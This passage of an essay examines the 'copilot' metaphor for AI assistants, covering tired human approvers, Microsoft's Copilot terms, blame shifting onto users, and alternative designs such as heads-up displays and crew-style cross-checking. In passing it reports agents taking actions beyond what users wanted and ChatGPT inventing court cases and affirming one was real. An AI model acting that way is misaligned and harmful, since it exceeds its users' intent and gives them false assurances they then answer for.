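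None of these figures measures how often people stop a harmful action, which matters most. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. They also suggest tracking whether people spend longer on requests for more complex actions. An employer could do both, but Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to rate employees.

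Anthropic responded to tired users by giving many of the approvals to another AI model. In the company's tests, that model missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It is hard to say whether a tired human would have done better. The user of such a system no longer monitors the agent closely, and is more like an airline manager who trusts the crew to check each other.

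### What Microsoft's terms make the user responsible for

Under Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot, in effect from 24 October 2025, users are "solely responsible" for the automated tasks ("Actions") that Copilot carries out at their request, and for "any results or consequences". Users also agree to cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees if a claim arises from their use of Copilot, and Microsoft doesn't promise that Copilot will work as intended.

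These terms give the user a captain's responsibility, and arguably more, since a captain shares hers with an airline. They don't ensure that the user can see what Copilot is doing or stop it. However, a contract between Microsoft and its customer doesn't determine what happens when someone else is harmed and sues, and consumer law in many countries limits how much a company can disclaim.

In the same terms, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Similar wording had been in the terms since 2023. After people noticed it in spring 2026, Microsoft said in April that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing, no longer reflected how people used it, and would change in the next update, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.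 ITPro notes that other AI companies also warn that their systems make mistakes, but don't describe them as entertainment.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft has made the promised change. Microsoft (2026) revised its general Services Agreement, which also applies to consumer Copilot, effective 30 September. Its summary of the changes lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clarification of which versions that section covers, but nothing about entertainment or responsibility for Actions. The separate Copilot terms could have changed without appearing in that summary.

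These terms, which describe Copilot as entertainment, don't normally cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version Microsoft sells to businesses for work such as contracts. They apply to consumers, who are the users least likely to have an employer, a lawyer or an IT department to share the responsibility with.

### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the human who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, where the public largely blamed the pilots, although automation had shaped the situation they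 had to take over.

Some experiments suggest that people do shift responsibility in this direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with a total of 1,801 people, based on stories about mistakes in processing bank loans. In the first, participants imagined working with a partner on loan decisions that turned out to be discriminatory. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 if the partner was an AI system and 40.8 if it was another employee. Across the four studies, participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner, whether they were judging themselves or someone else, and whether the mistake was a filing error or caused serious harm.

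The stories gave no reason to think the human was at fault. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, and that this helped explain the shift. But the shift isn't obviously a mistake. A machine can't apologise or pay compensation, so a person may reasonably expect to answer for more when working with one. The studies also compared teammates with each other, so they are weak evidence about whether people overlook the bank or the software's maker when assigning blame. In Petersen and Almor's experiment, students blamed the company more than the AI.

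Lawyers who file invented citations can look like examples of a moral crumple zone. In the best-known case, a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the citations. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

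Elish's idea doesn't fit this case, because the lawyers had plenty of control, even though they were penalized for an error the machine made. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes, and nothing reached the court until LoDuca signed it. The lawyers were trained to know that citations need checking. They also made things worse by standing by the cases after the other side had failed to find them.

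A 2025 case is a better test because the court punished people who hadn't used the AI. In a lawsuit against Walmart, eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used the AI tool $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion although they hadn't read it. This seems fair too, because courts treat a signature as a promise that somebody has checked, and either colleague could have read the motion or withheld their signature.

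People without lawyers are closer to Elish's description. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write her defence against eviction may have no access to a legal database and may not know that chatbots can make up cases. Courts have penalised some people in that position, though they tend to be more forgiving with them than with lawyers.

The best fit is probably an employee who has to approve an agent's work at a pace someone else sets. If she has two hours a day to approve 300 actions, she has 24 seconds for each. If she approves a bad one, the log will show her name and the time she clicked, but it may not show who set the pace.

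### When a clear hierarchy helps

Brigitte Nerlich, who writes the Making Science Public blog, says the word "copilot" suggests an autonomous system to investors and a subordinate one to users and regulators. She calls this "strategic ambiguity" and thinks it makes responsibility easier to shift.

Microsoft's consumer terms give her some support. They open by welcoming users to "your personal AI companion" and later warn them not to rely on it for anything important. Microsoft's claim that its Autopilot agents need "no constant monitoring" doesn't contradict its rule that users are solely responsible for what Copilot does, because the claim is about a business product and the rule is in the consumer terms. It is also normal for a seller to praise a product while its lawyers limit the company's liability.

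Sellen and Horvitz would reply that a clear hierarchy, with the human in command, removes the ambiguity about who is accountable. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Without a rule that some person or company is accountable for what the machine does, more companies would try that defence.

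The reply works well for the lawyers. A lawyer who knows that a judge may fine her for a false citation has a reason to check her citations, and she is able to. Holding her responsible changes what she does, which is a large part of why we assign responsibility.

The hierarchy works badly for the employee who has 24 seconds per approval. She already knows she is responsible, and knowing it more clearly won't give her more time. The hierarchy makes it obvious whom to blame but does little to prevent the error. Responsibility would do more good if it fell on whoever sets the number of approvals, because that person can change the number.

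The reply only partly holds for the overnight agent. Its named user can fairly be held responsible for the limits she set and for leaving it running, but not for a fault that neither she nor her employer could have known about, just as a captain isn't held responsible for a crack inside an engine. The employer should be responsible for giving her too many agents to supervise, and the maker for faults in the agent. Aviation divides responsibility among captain, airline and manufacturer in roughly this way, and it is still clear that the captain is in command.

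A captain can also refuse to fly an aircraft she thinks is unsafe, even if the airline wants it to leave. An employee may have no such choice if her company has told her to use an agent and would mark her down for doing the work by hand. If she can't refuse to run the agent, her employer has kept that part of the command and should take the responsibility that goes with it.

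## Would another comparison describe AI assistants better?

Another comparison can describe a particular use of an AI assistant better than "copilot" does, but none of the main candidates covers all of drafting, advice and unattended work. These comparisons are still useful to designers because each one leads to a different product.

### A better cockpit instead of a second pilot

In an October 1992 talk, *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, discussed "interface agents", programs meant to act as personal helpers. Weiser (1992) asked how a computer should help a pilot avoid a collision. A program modelled on a copilot would watch the aircraft's systems, answer questions and, if another plane came too close, call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred "a simpler, better airplane", whose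 windows, controls and displays would keep the pilot always aware of the traffic around her, so that she would be no more likely to fly into another aircraft than to walk into a wall.

Weiser used the copilot only as an example and mainly objected to the idea of the computer as an English butler who knows his employer's habits, friends and goals. He thought eyeballs and hands were better models than a person, because people use them without noticing. An assistant keeps the computer in the foreground, where the user has to deal with it as well as her work. People also seldom know exactly what they want before they start, so they can't just give orders. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser mocked the ideal of a computer "like a human being, only more obedient", and asked whether aeroplanes are like birds.

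He also listed the weaknesses of his own position: a good butler is hard to notice too, people may simply want a butler, and an agent is better suited to some jobs, such as filtering information or deciding who may interrupt you.

Airliners ended up with both of his answers to the collision problem. Their collision-avoidance equipment shows nearby aircraft on a display, and if one gets dangerously close, a recorded voice tells the crew to climb or descend. Pilots have to obey the voice at once. They aren't supposed to dodge on the strength of the display alone, because it can't show which way the other crew is about to go, whereas the equipment in the two aircraft coordinates so that one climbs and the other descends. So Weiser's picture of the airspace is better for staying out of trouble, and the spoken order is better in the last half minute. (The voice isn't much like a copilot, though.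 It has one job and nobody discusses anything with it.)

Geoffrey Litt, a software researcher, revived the argument 33 years later in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025), where he takes the head-up display, or HUD, as his model. A HUD is a transparent screen in front of the pilot that shows information such as the horizon and altitude, so she can read it without looking down. Litt's everyday example, which he credits to the researcher Jeffrey Heer, is the spelling checker. It underlines a misspelled word in red, so the writer sees a mistake she would have missed without having to chat with an assistant about spelling.

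Litt's other example is debugging. A programmer could ask an agent to fix a bug, but Litt has sometimes found it more effective to have AI build a custom debugger that shows what the program is doing as it runs. He can then find the bug himself, and he may notice other problems he wasn't looking for. If an agent had fixed the bug for him, he would have learned nothing about the program.

The argument for displays is good when users can already do the work, but much weaker when they can't. A spelling checker's red line helps only a writer who will recognise the right spelling. Garmin Autoland's designers gave the passenger a button that makes the plane land itself rather than better instruments. A display can also encourage automation bias. Many spelling checkers ignore "form" typed for "from", and a writer who trusts the absence of red lines may not reread the page. Litt had to trust his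 AI-written debugger to show correctly what the program was doing.

Litt doesn't claim that HUDs are always better. He thinks routine, predictable work may suit an assistant, just as pilots let the autopilot hold the aircraft straight and level. In his example, a pilot who has hit a flock of birds and has to land in the Hudson needs manual control and excellent instruments. The example is awkward for him because having a copilot also mattered in the actual landing in 2009. The first officer was flying when the birds hit. The captain took the controls, and the first officer worked through the checklist for restarting the engines.

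Some of Weiser's admirers go further than Litt. In *Eyeballs, not assistants*, the writer Robin Sloan (2025) thinks one page of the 1992 slides is more accurate than every pitch for an AI agent put together. Litt has since spent time on how to work with agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a talk in which Litt argued that people need to understand the code an agent writes well enough to keep taking part in the work. This is close to his case for the debugger, but here he accepts that the agent will write the code.

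### A better idea of the crew

One reply to Litt is that designers took too little from the cockpit. *There's something in the water* (2025), a blog post by a veteran builder of social and multiplayer software, agrees that software needs better displays but objects that nobody "is a copilot anymore". Pilots speak of the "pilot flying" and the "pilot not flying", and both are responsible for the flight. The author wants products that let people and AI share the right information and catch each other's mistakes, and wants designers to build for teams as well as individuals.

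The claim about language is exaggerated. Airlines still employ first officers, who rank below captains whichever of them is flying. AeroXplorer's *The Cockpit’s Next Revolution*, an article on an aviation website, reports a common view that the monitoring pilot has the heavier workload. This may be relevant to employers who assume that checking an AI's work is the easy half of the job.

An AI assistant designed to work like a member of a flight crew would be quite different from a chat window. It would get its information separately from the user, speak up when the work departed from the plan, and ask the user to respond. They would occasionally swap roles, with the user writing the report and the assistant checking it, which would also keep the user in practice. This design could keep the name "copilot", but it would need an assistant that objects at the right moments, which current models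 do unreliably, and a user who can tell whether the objections are right.

The crew and HUD comparisons also overlap. Litt treats the spelling checker as a display, while Sellen and Horvitz give it as an example of software monitoring a person. It fits both comparisons because it checks a person's work like a colleague and displays what it finds. The comparisons differ mostly on whether the software should talk.

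### Tools, interns, coaches and autopilots

John Naughton objects that "copilot" makes dependence and lost skill seem natural, which is an objection to the job as well as to the manner. His article, "Ten metaphors for AI", appeared in the Observer in April 2026, according to Making Science Public's *Is ‘cultural technology’ a metaphor for AI?* (2026), though the blog's later post on copilots says the Guardian. Naughton calls "copilot" the industry's favourite metaphor and complains that the software keeps offering to write people's emails.

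Naughton is right that the word "copilot" makes dependence sound normal. It is normal on an airliner, where each pilot depends on the other. But airlines don't treat lost skill as normal, and their pilots train in simulators to prevent it. Naughton's complaint about skill is really that sellers adopted the word without providing similar training.

Naughton prefers to call AI a "cultural technology", a phrase from the psychologist Alison Gopnik that groups it with writing, printing and libraries. As Making Science Public points out, this is hardly a metaphor, because AI is literally a technology and cultural. The phrase is a sensible corrective for anyone who pictures an artificial mind, but it isn't much help to an accountant who wants to know whether to check a total. The comparison with libraries also misses that AI assistants can take actions, such as sending emails.

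The simplest alternative is to compare an AI assistant to a tool. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued against human-like software agents since the 1990s, and in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* he proposed "supertools" in place of machine teammates. One of his examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but shows the photographer a preview and lets her decide what picture to take. A tool can therefore be highly automated and still give its user a great deal of control.

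The tool comparison describes autocomplete well, and a photo editor with AI features. It fits less well once the software does most of the work. Persuasion's *Why AI Is a Train, Not a Bicycle* recalls that Steve Jobs compared the computer to a bicycle, which multiplies the effort of a rider who still has to pedal. In early 2023 Satya Nadella said that with ChatGPT "we went from the bicycle to the steam engine", and a train moves its passengers without any effort from them. Calling AI a tool also makes the user responsible in advance for what goes wrong, as Scaman observes in *The Naming of Things*. That is fair with a hammer, because the carpenter can see what it is doing.

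The intern was the popular comparison of 2023. Nielsen, a usability specialist, writes in *4 Metaphors for Working with AI* that he first saw it that May in articles by Ethan Mollick, a management professor. An intern is eager, makes beginner's mistakes and needs supervision. Nielsen thinks the comparison was excellent advice in early 2023 but had become too limiting by late 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the objection is stronger now. An intern also knows less than her supervisor about nearly everything, whereas an assistant may know more law than the person supervising it and still invent a case. Assistants also may not remember corrections, as an intern usually does after the second one.

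In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Brake argues that comparisons such as the coworker, the intern and the tutor are mostly advice on how to use AI, though they look like descriptions of it. This seems right, and it explains why the intern comparison has lasted. "Check it as you would check an intern" is decent advice even if the software resembles an intern in no other way.

A coach leaves the work to the learner. Sellen and Horvitz suggest that designers consider this comparison when they want people to build skills that last after the AI is switched off. *Choosing to Stay Human*, a post in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes some evidence that this can work. In a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, with close to 1,000 students, an AI tutor chose a personal sequence of problems for some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in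 a final exam taken without AI, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The gain is modest, but it took no extra teaching time. In the mathematics trial, by contrast, practice with a basic GPT-4 tutor lowered exam scores.

But most people who ask for a sales report want the report, and a coach who made them write it would irritate them. A coach also has to be more reliable than an intern, because the learner can't catch the coach's mistakes.

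The FAA considers the autopilot the proper aviation comparison for AI, and some defenders of "copilot" end up describing one. Networking Nerd's *Copilot Not Autopilot* compares good use of AI to a pilot taking the controls for landing because she can think beyond the instrument readings. The advice is sound, but the example involves a machine that guides the approach, with no second pilot. The autopilot comparison makes supervision central without suggesting that the AI is a colleague. However, unlike an autopilot, an agent told to "sort out the supplier problem" has no definite settings to keep to.

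### The comparisons side by side

The table shows what each comparison implies if taken literally, with the captain as the copilot's user. The last row gives the usual position of an AI assistant.

| | Who does the work? | Who checks it? | What must the user already know? | Who vouches for the system or helper? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (first officer) | Both pilots, in turns | The other pilot | How to do the whole job | Examiners and the airline | The captain and the airline |
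| Head-up display | The user | The user, with help from the display | How to do the job and read the display | An aviation authority | The user and her employer |
| Tool | The user | The user | How to handle the tool and judge the result | The maker | The user, unless the tool is faulty |
| Junior colleague or intern | The intern | The supervisor | Enough to correct the work | Whoever hired the intern | The supervisor and the employer |
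| Coach | The learner | The coach | Very little at first | Past results, sometimes a qualification | The learner |
| Autopilot | The equipment, within its settings | Both pilots | How to fly without it | An aviation authority | The captain and the airline |
| AI assistant in an office | Either, depending on the task | The user, if anyone | Nothing, as a rule | Mostly the developer | Usually the user or her employer |

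Of these comparisons, only the coach is meant for a beginner. The others require a user who knows enough to do the job or judge the result, so replacing "copilot" with "tool" or "intern" wouldn't solve the problem of the untrained user.

The table leaves out the most memorable recent comparison because it describes a workplace. In an interview with Salon, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow distinguishes a "centaur", a person assisted by a machine, from a "reverse centaur", a person whom the machine in effect directs. The employee with 24 seconds for each approval is a reverse centaur. A colleague using the same software at her own pace would be a centaur. The employer decides which of the two each employee is, so no name for the software could distinguish them.

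### One spreadsheet, three designs

Suppose an office manager has a budget with one row for each of twelve branches. The formula for the total leaves out the last row, Leeds, which has £45,000. Somebody has also typed York's £63,000 as £36,000, so the total is £72,000 too low. She suspects something is wrong.

If the designers had an intern in mind, she hands over the file and gets it back corrected. The product then needs to list every change and let her undo each one. The assistant will probably find the Leeds error, because the formula doesn't match the rows above it. It may miss York, since £36,000 is a plausible budget. If it rebuilds the whole file, it may also introduce new errors. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, noted that demonstrations of new agents in July 2025 came with remarks such as "it got 98% of the numbers right", and he asked whether that was good or a deal-killer.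 In a budget with 300 figures, 98% means six are wrong, and she doesn't know which. Newer agents should make fewer errors, but she would still need to know where to look for them.

With a head-up display, she keeps working in the spreadsheet while the display shades the cells that feed each total. Leeds stands out because it is the only branch without shading, though she has to know that it belongs in the total. She may also notice that a tax rate applies to eleven branches instead of twelve, which she hadn't thought to ask about. But York is shaded like the rest, so the designers would need another overlay to reveal its error, perhaps one that marks any branch whose budget has changed sharply since last year.

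A design based on a crew would give the assistant the twelve budget requests that the branches sent in. The assistant would add them up without looking at her total and tell her, before she sent the file, that the two figures differ by £72,000. It would then trace the difference to Leeds and York. Of the three designs, only this one reliably brings up the York error, because the assistant works from separate evidence. It also takes the most work to set up, and it will sometimes interrupt her when nothing is wrong. For example, head office may have left Leeds out on purpose because the branch is closing, and she would have to know that and overrule the assistant.

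The crew is probably the best model for this spreadsheet if the branches' requests are on file. If they aren't, the assistant has nothing independent to check against, and the display is safer because the manager can see what it shows.

### What a plain description would say

Any single comparison tends to capture one part of what AI does and leave out the rest, as Internazionale's *Un pappagallo dopato che si specchia* (2026) argues of metaphors from the "stochastic parrot" onwards. People also take comparisons too far. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, gives an example from research. Its author considers human learning a better model for training AI than classical statistics. That model suggests that an AI, like a child, should benefit greatly from learning material in a sensible order, but he had yet to see a convincing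 demonstration of this.

Choosing one comparison is even harder for a product that drafts letters, answers questions about pensions and emails suppliers overnight. The intern comparison suits the letters quite well, but it assumes supervision. The user may know too little about pensions to supervise the answers, and nobody is supervising when the emails go out. Nielsen suggests changing the comparison with the task, which is reasonable advice for a user but hard to follow when labelling a product.

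The alternative to another comparison is to say what the software does. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that human-like language oversells these systems and hides the people who build and use them. They recall a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he advised a researcher who had named part of his program UNDERSTAND to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that it understood. The test works well on "copilot", because if Microsoft's product were called G0034, customers would have to find out whether it ever checks their work, objects to a bad instruction or takes over when they are away.

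Strictly plain wording has problems too. Bender and Inie reject even the statement that AI makes "mistakes". Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning* suggests replacing "hallucination" with "predictive text failure". But Internazionale objects to "hallucination" partly because it implies a breakdown, when the same process produces both true and false answers. "Failure" also implies a breakdown. A warning such as "this may be false, so check it against the contract" would help most users more.

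A useful plain description would answer the table's questions for the task at hand. A notice beside a draft letter might read, "Software wrote this from your request and two of your files. Nobody has checked it." The notice for the pension question might read, "This answer may be wrong even if it sounds certain. Ask an adviser before you move any money." The one for the overnight agent might read, "This program will email suppliers in your name until 7 a.m. It will ask before it agrees to spend more than £500. Priya Shah is responsible for it and can stop it here."

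These notices are too long to be names, and people learn to skip notices. They would work best where somebody is about to act, such as next to the button that sends the letter. Companies may also dislike them, because an honest answer to "who has checked this?" would often be "nobody".
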